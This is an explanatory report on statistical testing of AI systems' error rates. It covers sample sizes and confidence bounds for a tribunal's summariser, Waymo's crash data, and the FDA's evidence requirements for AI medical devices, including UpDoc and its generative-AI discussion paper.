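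The grader also has to be independent of the system it grades. A difficult fingerprint may mislead two examiners in the same way, so PCAST rejected a Department of Justice suggestion to calculate the chance of a shared error by multiplying the examiners' error rates. At 1 in 604 each, that would have given about 1 in 365,000. Two copies of one AI model are even more likely to fail on the same page, so the grader should be a different model, preferably from another developer. Trained readers should also regrade a random sample that includes summaries the AI grader passed, because checking only the ones it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

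## How many test cases are enough

A small test can make a poor system look good by luck. If 2 percent of the contractor's summaries contain a critical error, a tester who checks 50 of them has a 36 percent chance of finding no critical errors. The tribunal should therefore compare its 1 percent limit with the upper confidence bound on the error rate, not with the error rate in the sample. PCAST wanted jurors to hear this upper bound for fingerprint errors.

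The bound is valid only if the tester picks files at random from those the system will handle and errors in different files are independent. Contractors can easily break both conditions accidentally.

### A test with no errors

Let *p* be the system's true rate of critical errors. The chance that one summary has no critical error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* summaries in a row have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

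(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which means *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Unless the test is tiny, this bound is very close to 3/*n*. A test of 100 files with no errors gives a bound of about 3 percent, and the 400-file test described earlier would give 0.75 percent.

The tribunal can also calculate the size of the test from its limit. It takes 299 files without a critical error to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many files. At two hours a file and $60 an hour, one reader would cost about $36,000 for the smaller test and $359,000 for the larger one.

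The 95 percent figure means that a system whose true error rate is 1 percent or more will pass the 299-file test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 percent chance of having an error rate below 1 percent. That chance also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

### Allowing a few errors

A rule that permits no errors rejects many good systems. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the contractor will pass the 299-file test only 22 percent of the time. The tribunal can allow some errors if it tests more files.

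Suppose it allows two. The chance of seeing at most two errors in *n* files is the sum of the chances of seeing none, one and two:

If each of *n* independent test cases has probability *p* of failing, the probability of at most two failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½ × *n* × (*n* − 1) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻².

If *p* is 1 percent, the tribunal needs 628 test cases, the smallest *n* that brings this sum to 5 percent or less. The three chances are then 0.18, 1.15 and 3.65 percent, which add up to 4.98 percent. Statisticians call this the exact binomial method, and it works for any number of errors.

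| Critical errors allowed | Files needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | over 99% |

All four tests protect claimants equally well, because a system at the limit passes each of them no more than 5 percent of the time. The larger tests mainly reduce the contractor's risk of failing with a system that is under the limit. A contractor that thinks its error rate is about 0.2 percent would probably choose the 628-file test, which costs about $75,000 with one reader. If its rate is nearer 0.5 percent, it has to pay for almost 2,000 files or accept a high risk of failing.

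The 400-file test is larger than the tribunal needs if the readers find no critical errors, but too small to allow even one. If they found two, the observed rate would be 0.5 percent, well below the limit, but the upper bound would be almost 1.6 percent, above it.

### Ten outputs from the same file

The contractor might try to save money by running each of 50 files ten times to get 500 test outputs. The reader would have to read only 50 files, but the outputs would not be independent. If the system can't read a doctor's handwriting, it will probably leave out that doctor's letter on most of the ten runs.

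Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of outputs per file and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same file. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the ten outputs in each file are always right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 500 outputs give about as much information as 179 independent ones. If none had a critical error, the upper bound would be about 1.7 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

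The correlation is hard to know in advance, and a clean test can't be used to estimate it because there are no errors to compare. If the correlation were 1, the 500 outputs would count as only 50 independent ones, and the bound would be 5.8 percent. Unless the contractor has good evidence from an earlier test, the tribunal should count files, not outputs. Repeated runs are useful for finding errors that occur only sometimes, but they can't replace new files.

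Files can also be related to each other. If 628 files come from three hospitals, they may share the same forms, scanners and doctors, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the country than 628 files from hospitals nationwide.

### Passing on the fifth try

A system with an error rate of exactly 1 percent passes a properly sized test about once in 20 tries. If the contractor runs five such tests, each on new files, the system has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A tribunal that sees only the passing result will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

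This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The contractor may change its instructions to the model after each failure and believe that the fifth version is better. It may be, but five equally poor versions would also produce at least one pass 23 percent of the time. The same calculation applies if five contractors with equally poor systems bid for the work.

Extending a test that is going badly is a less obvious kind of retry. Suppose the contractor plans to test 299 files, finds one critical error, and then continues to 473 because a test of that size allows one error. Either plan is sound if the contractor chooses it beforehand, but switching between them gives a system at the limit a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

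The tribunal should therefore require the contractor to register each test before it begins and report every result. It can also make each test stricter. If it expects up to five attempts, it can allow a 1 percent chance of a wrong pass on each, which keeps the overall chance below 5 percent. A test that allows no errors then needs 459 files instead of 299.

Retries can also inflate the score within a single test. If a system writes a good summary of a difficult file only half the time, at least one of five attempts will be good 97 percent of the time. A contractor that reports its best attempt overstates the quality the tribunal will get, unless somebody reads all five summaries and can tell which is best.

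### Groups that disappear in the average

In an earlier example, the system made critical errors in 5 percent of files that consisted mostly of handwritten psychiatric notes and in about 0.6 percent of the others. The handwritten files were a tenth of the total, so a random sample of 299 would include only about 30 of them. The chance of finding no critical errors in those 30 would be 21 percent, and even then the upper bound on the critical error rate for handwritten files would be almost 10 percent.

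To show that the error rate is below 1 percent for each group, the tribunal needs 299 clean files from each. Five groups would take 1,495 files, and a system with a true error rate of 0.1 percent in every group would pass all five tests only 22 percent of the time. The tribunal could reasonably keep the 1 percent limit overall and set a looser one for each group, such as 3 percent, which takes 99 clean files per group. It should choose the groups before the test, since anyone who divides the results in enough ways afterwards will find a group that looks bad by chance.

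The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles driven by the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars were involved in 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4 percent more crashes than people. The Austin sample was small, so that figure is weak evidence that the cars are worse than people there, though the overall 68 percent is also weak evidence that they are better.

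### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation authorities usually want catastrophic failures in an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail.

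By the rule of 3/*n*, demonstrating this rate would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written in the same year by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. It calculates that a proper test would last 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

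To shorten testing, a deployer could repair each fault as it appears and use the trend to predict how reliable the software has become. The trend usually flattens, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the deployer can rule that out only by running the software for a long time without failure.

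Another shortcut is redundancy. If three teams each write a program that fails once in a million runs, and the system goes wrong only when two of them fail together, the system should fail about three times in a trillion runs. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

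A feasible test also cannot show that the failures are independent. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably include no joint failures. The testers might conclude that the programs fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

These arguments apply only to very small failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that it is possible to quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. The tribunal's system partly qualifies because it could probably summarise a year's files in days, but people would still have to check the summaries. To show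 an error rate below one in a million, they would have to check 3 million files, which is 150 years of appeals and 6 million hours of reading, so a contractor who claims to have shown such a rate by testing has not done the testing required.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are safe. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

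This is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies and the goal is only to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars were actually 20 percent safer, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are safer at all. If they were only 5 percent safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so detecting a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles.

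A decade later, Waymo has driven that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, on surface streets in and around five US cities. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
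| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first two rows contain hundreds of expected crashes, so chance can't explain the difference. The third has fewer, but the result is still convincing. The figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The 95 percent upper bound for 3 observed crashes is below 8, so if the human figure is right, Waymo's rate is at least 86 percent lower.

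Outsiders can download the data behind these figures and repeat the analysis, which matters because Waymo publishes the figures itself. Waymo also has to report the crashes to the federal government. IIHS did its own study of an earlier period and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

Waymo's data do not yet support a claim about deaths. The company says it has not driven far enough to make one, and it does not report deaths separately. Even if nobody had died in a crash with its cars, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also not quite the right standard, because it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

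Claims about a single city can also be weak. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, and would have none about 15 percent of the time. Waymo's figure of 87 percent fewer injury crashes of any severity in Atlanta is much better evidence because it rests on many more crashes.

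Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, since dividing them would leave too few for each. The results show that the service as a whole has been safer than human driving. They are less direct evidence about the version on the road today, and a company that completely replaced its software could not automatically count the 271 million miles as evidence for the new version.

Waymo could prove so much partly because an 82 percent reduction is far easier to detect than the 20 percent Kalra and Paddock considered. Similarly, the tribunal needs relatively few test cases to show that an excellent system meets its limit, but many more to show that a system only just does. Most of Waymo's evidence came from carrying passengers after regulators had let its cars onto the road, so an institution that wants proof before it accepts a system cannot ask for evidence of this kind.

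### A public limit and a statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a general procedure for certifying AI systems before use. It criticizes the EU's AI Act and similar rules for requiring high-risk systems to be safe without specifying an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Under the proposed procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

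The first stage is a good idea for the same reasons that the tribunal should set its own limit before testing. Because the limit is public, anyone can also repeat the test and check whether the certificate was right.

The test is less convincing. It uses a tool called RoMA, which makes many copies of an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, each with a small random change, such as added glare. For each copy, RoMA records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be converted to one, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. A second tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over many pictures and adds a margin for chance.

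gRoMA starts only from pictures that the system has already classified correctly. If a braking system misses 1 pedestrian in 20 in ordinary daylight, those pictures never enter the calculation. The certificate therefore covers how stable the correct answers are, not how often the system is right. A tribunal that used the same method would learn whether small changes to a file spoil a good summary, but not how many summaries were bad to begin with.

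The bell curve is another weak point, because rare failures lie in its far tail, where there are few or no observations. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 percent of exact calculations on small networks. That is accurate enough to be useful for a failure rate of 5 percent, but not to establish a rate of one in a billion. They also acknowledge that the scores often don't fit the curve when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. RoMA's estimates were still close in one such check, but the formal guarantee doesn't hold in such cases.

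Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They note that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples needed for 99 percent confidence, but they don't state the number. Keeping the margin of error alone within the limit would take about 2.3 billion billion pictures. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare failures because it doesn't take their rarity into account. For the tribunal's 1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, it would require almost 15,000 clean files, where the binomial method requires 299. The braking limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per picture, and the system processes many pictures every second.

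Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept and report no test results from it, so it doesn't show that anybody can certify a real system this way. The tribunal could keep their first stage and replace the second with the ordinary binomial test on randomly chosen files.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The contractor may object that the binomial test ignores other evidence, such as an earlier test in which the same system processed 300 files for an insurer without a critical error. Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The tribunal starts with a prior, which describes how likely it thinks each possible error rate is given that evidence, and updates it with the new test results. The result is a probability that the error rate is below 1 percent, which is what most people wrongly think a 95 percent confidence level means.

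If the tribunal starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, it needs 298 clean files to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent, almost the same as the ordinary result. If it also decides that the insurer's files are similar enough to count for half, the earlier test is worth 150 clean files, and the tribunal needs only 148 more, about half as many.

The saving depends entirely on the decision to count the insurer's files at half weight. Crediting the system with 150 clean files means assuming, before the new test, a 78 percent chance that it meets the limit. If the insurer's files were all short and typed, it may be wrong to count them, and the 148 new files alone would show only that the error rate is below 2 percent.

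Littlewood and Strigini show how much worse this becomes for very reliable systems. Without any prior evidence, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000. In their example, someone wants to conclude that the software has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. She would have to believe before the test that the chance was already about 46 percent, so the test adds almost nothing to her prior belief.

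A good record with other products doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is 11 in 12. That leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure, even if the new project is similar to the old ones, which is hard to establish for software.

The tribunal can also be cautious about expert opinion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who can give only a claim and her confidence in it. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the tribunal's system makes critical errors in fewer than 1 percent of files. If the tribunal assumes that the system would make a critical error in every file if her claim is false, the chance of one in the next file could be as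 high as 10.9 percent. That assumption is too pessimistic for a system that has already produced some good summaries, but the result shows how little a confident opinion proves when nobody has said how often the system might fail if the opinion is wrong.

Bayesian methods seem most useful to the tribunal when the prior evidence is real tests on similar files, and least useful when it is the contractor's confidence in its own work. The contractor gains from an optimistic prior, so the tribunal should choose the prior itself, before the test. It should also ask for a result based only on the new files, so that a claimant who rejects the insurer's test can see what the new files show.

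## What medical software has to show before clearance

For medical software sold in the US, the FDA largely decides whether the deployer must run a statistical test of how often the system fails. It does this by sorting products into three routes to market. Most AI products take a route that mainly requires comparison with an older product, and many reach hospitals without any published study in patients.

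### The three routes to market

The FDA treats much medical software as a device and divides devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk).

| Route | Devices that use it | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Mostly Class II devices that resemble one already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the predicate |
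| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate | The rules for all devices, plus any special ones for this type, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective |

In a 510(k), the company names a predicate device with the same intended use and compares the two devices' technology. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory and software tests are often enough to show this.

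A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The first company therefore pays for most of the evidence, and its competitors can follow more cheaply. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, mostly through the 510(k) route.

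### Why equivalence is not benefit

Showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to an older one does not show that either benefits patients. Suppose a new AI tool finds as many small lung growths on scans as an older tool. The two may be equivalent, but if most of the extra growths they find are harmless and lead to needless biopsies, patients could be worse off with either tool than without one.

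Small losses can also add up. Suppose the original device detects 90 percent of cases, and each new device may be 2 percentage points worse than its predicate. After five generations, a device that detects only 80 percent could be cleared, although it would have failed a direct comparison with the original. The FDA does not use a fixed margin like this, but any comparison with the latest product has the same weakness.

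The 510(k) route makes more sense when the predicate has good evidence behind it and the change is small. A company that makes a thermometer easier to read shouldn't have to prove again that measuring temperature is useful. Requiring new trials for every minor improvement would also keep old versions in use longer.

The disability tribunal's contractor might similarly argue that another tribunal already uses a comparable product. This would be useful if the other tribunal had measured the product's critical errors on similar files, but otherwise it would show only that two tribunals were taking the same risk.

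### How many AI devices had clinical validation

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 AI devices for a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 percent. Companies had tested 144 on existing patient data and 148 prospectively, on patients enrolled or data collected after the study began. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

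The 43 percent figure probably overstates how many devices had no clinical testing, because companies can give the FDA results that are never made public. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device can't use results it hasn't seen.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

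This suggests that missing validation and recalls are linked, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices and accounted for more than nine-tenths of the recalls. Such companies may sell more units, watch them more closely or put out more minor updates. A recall can also be a software correction that leaves the device in use. The early timing is more worrying, because a realistic test before launch had some chance of finding a fault that appears within months.

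Companies that bring AI devices to market tend to reply that studies before launch are the wrong way to look for failures. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that takes devices through FDA review, makes this argument at length. It points out that such a study covers one version of the device and one group of patients, and that the device company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the device and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

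Innolitics would benefit from lighter requirements, but it is right about what a single study can miss. The recall figures also fit its argument, since somebody noticed those faults in use, but by then patients had been exposed to them. A petition to the FDA goes further than Innolitics and would exempt certain radiology software, including programs that help detect disease on scans, from 510(k) review before sale, according to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026).

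### UpDoc: a language model around a fixed dosing rule

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the target blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by typing or talking to the app. Software then applies the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose.

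In June 2026 the company announced that UpDoc was the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose, so the same recorded inputs always produce the same instruction.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc in December 2025 (K253281) as substantially equivalent to the d-Nav System. Both systems calculate the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes, but d-Nav patients enter their readings on a keypad or send them from a linked glucose meter. UpDoc added voice and chat, and it can record symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

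Both products fall under the regulatory category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", although neither involves the lungs. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) explains that the category covers several kinds of medical calculator and that its regulation has no detailed requirements for AI.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out the evidence for UpDoc. The table compares that evidence with what a hospital might want to know.

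| Question | Evidence in the FDA's summary |
|---|---|
| Can people use it without dangerous mistakes? | Usability tests with adults who have type 2 diabetes and with clinicians who manage the disease. The summary doesn't give the number of participants |
| Does the software follow its design? | Test records, risk analysis and other documents, at the level for software that could seriously harm patients |
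| Is it secure? | Documents on cybersecurity |
| How often does the conversation record a wrong fact? | No figure |
| Do patients control their blood glucose better? | None. The entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable" |

Because the design was narrow, the company did not have to prove that a language model can choose a safe dose, diagnose a symptom or revise a treatment plan. Innolitics thinks this is probably why the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring a De Novo request. The company also did not have to run a trial to show that patients benefit, because the intended use matched d-Nav's.

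The language model can still cause harm by recording the wrong fact. Suppose a patient says her glucose is 50, which is dangerously low, and the app records 150. That is above a typical target range of 80 to 130, so the algorithm might raise her insulin when it should lower it, even though it applied the clinician's rules correctly.

UpDoc has several safeguards against misrecorded glucose readings. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20 percent, and a patient can connect a glucose meter instead of reporting the number herself. But if 10,000 patients each spoke one reading a day and the app got 1 in 500 wrong, it would record 20 wrong readings every day. The FDA's summary refers to comprehensive testing across the situations the company expected, which may well have included such mistakes, but a hospital can't learn the error rate from the summary.

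Some clinical evidence supports the general idea. Innolitics traces UpDoc to a 2021–2022 randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based AI system for managing insulin. According to the trial's report in *JAMA Network Open*, 13 of the 16 patients who used the system reached good glucose control, compared with 4 of 16 who had standard care. The result is encouraging, but the trial was very small. It also tested an earlier system, so it is weak evidence about how well UpDoc's current language model understands patients.

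The FDA's public documents on UpDoc refer only to a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model. Innolitics notes that they do not identify the model, its version or its instructions. Innolitics was unsure whether the product announced in June was the one the FDA had cleared, although Steptoe treats them as the same.

In September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. This seems to contradict UpDoc's announcement, but the definition of the term may explain the difference. In 2024 the FDA used it for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. An official could reasonably say that UpDoc's essential output is the dose, which the language model does not calculate.

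Other developers can copy this design when a fixed rule can make the important decision. The tribunal's contractor can't easily copy it, because the task is to decide what to leave out of a summary, and no simple rule can do that.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on products that rely more heavily on a language model. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains 26 questions. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in future applications. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

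The FDA usually expects software makers to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency doubts this is practical for generative AI, because the range of possible conversations may be too large. Sampling can work even with a large range, since a few hundred files chosen at random can show the tribunal's error rate however varied the files are. But a new medical chatbot has no past conversations to sample from, and people may use it in ways its developer did not expect.

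The FDA's alternative is loosely based on how doctors qualify. Medical students take exams, work under supervision and continue to be assessed, but they aren't tested on every patient they might meet. A device would similarly go through "benchmarking", which means standard tests away from patients, then "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions.

Both stages would apply to "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", so a high medical exam score for the underlying model alone would not be enough. Developers of underlying models could file confidential information about them with the FDA, but the company selling the device would still have to test it.

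### The grid of activity and consequence

The amount of evidence required would depend on where a function falls on a grid much like the one the FDA drafted for AI in drug submissions. One axis is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples of how the two combine.

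| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs or directs | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. A chatbot that tells someone to double a dose is still directing them, even if it adds "talk to your doctor". Long conversations also need testing as a whole, because one that begins with general information may end with an instruction.

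The FDA is considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. The agency raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA lists advice on adjusting long-acting insulin as an example of a high-risk function. UpDoc gives such advice, and the FDA cleared it without a clinical study. The two positions are consistent if the fixed algorithm and the clinician's limits remove most of the risk, but the grid alone doesn't show how much credit a company should get for such safeguards.

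The grid also doesn't show how much evidence each position requires. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists this among the main gaps, along with how the grid relates to Classes I to III. As with the framework for drug submissions, a company can agree with the FDA that its product is high-risk and still not know whether to test 300 cases or 3,000.

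### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover, with the choice depending on the device's use and risk.

| Element | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sends people to urgent care when they need it, and not when they don't |
| Staying within its scope | Resists attempts to push it into other uses, without refusing proper requests |
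| Expressing uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to a clinician when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and notices dangerous drug combinations |
| Gathering information | Asks useful follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Handling numbers | Converts units, adjusts doses for weight and questions implausible values |
| Communication | Uses language the person understands and doesn't encourage blind trust |
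| Consistency | Gives sound answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Works for people of different backgrounds, accents and reading levels |
| Acting as an agent | Plans safely, notices when a tool fails and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

The first element shows why a tester has to count both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people with chest pain use a chatbot and 200 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody but sends 9,800 people there unnecessarily. Another chatbot recognises 95 percent of the heart attacks and reassures 90 percent of the other people, so it misses 10 heart attacks and sends 980 people to hospital unnecessarily. Which is better depends on the harm from each kind of error, so a company should report both kinds.

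A device can score well on each of ten elements and still fail on at least one of them in many conversations. Suppose it fails on each element in 2 percent of conversations. If the failures always coincide, 98 percent of conversations are free of them, but if they never do, only 80 percent are. An institution that cares about whole conversations has to measure directly how many are free of failures.

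The FDA would want companies to set their methods and pass marks before testing and to use graders independent of both the company and the model's developer. Innolitics highlights a sentence that would hold AI graders to the same standard of independence. Where no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

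### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may miss problems that come from real patients, records or the way a clinic works. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, roughly in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Method | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | How people would have responded to its questions and answers |
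| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but its outputs don't affect care | Whether clinicians would follow a wrong output or ignore a right one |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients and talk to the device | Illnesses and ways of speaking that the actors don't portray |
| Clinician adjudication | Qualified clinicians judge its output on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a device or a person produced it | Errors that the clinicians also overlook |
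| Prospective study | Researchers follow people as they use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, and what happens outside the study's sites |

The order is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence. A shadow deployment on 5,000 cases could give a better estimate of a device's error rate than a prospective study of 40 patients, though only a prospective study could show that patients fared better. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case. It also acknowledges that these studies may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how companies should choose sample sizes.

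In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) regards benchmarking and confirmation as essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She thinks a pass mark should follow from a statement of what the device is supposed to do, and that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain how to write such a statement for software whose outputs vary. The tribunal faced this problem when it had to define a critical error before it could set a limit.

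### Where Microsoft's diagnostic study fits

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80 percent and the physicians in 47 percent.

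In the FDA's terms this is benchmarking, mainly of clinical knowledge and information gathering. It is a better benchmark than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask, as it would with a standardised patient. But simulated cases leave out patients who forget when the pain started or misunderstand the question, and someone has already turned a messy medical history into a case that can be solved.

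The study is strong evidence that the system diagnoses cases of this kind better than generalists do under the same conditions. The emergency result is probably more relevant to hospitals than the larger gap on the very hard cases. A generalist would usually refer a patient with a very hard case to a specialist, so her score working alone understates the quality of care the patient would get. The journal publishes its cases, so a tester has to make sure the model did not learn the answers in training.

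The study does not show how often the system would raise a false alarm in people who have nothing seriously wrong, as is true of many who seek care. It also does not show whether doctors who use the system make better decisions, since they may reject its correct answers or accept its mistakes. A correct diagnosis does not always help, because the treatment may be the same either way.

Given these results, a hospital could reasonably run the system on its own past records and then in shadow deployment. A claim that patients recover faster or die less often would need a prospective study, preferably one that randomly assigns patients to doctors with or without the system.

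### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA took comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and model developers, objects to the term "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability that the tests can't demonstrate. It wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. The objection is a good one, because a doctor who passes an exam on one part of medicine has usually learned related material too, while AI models can have much stranger gaps. But the FDA's proposal already ties testing to the intended use, so the practical difference may be small.

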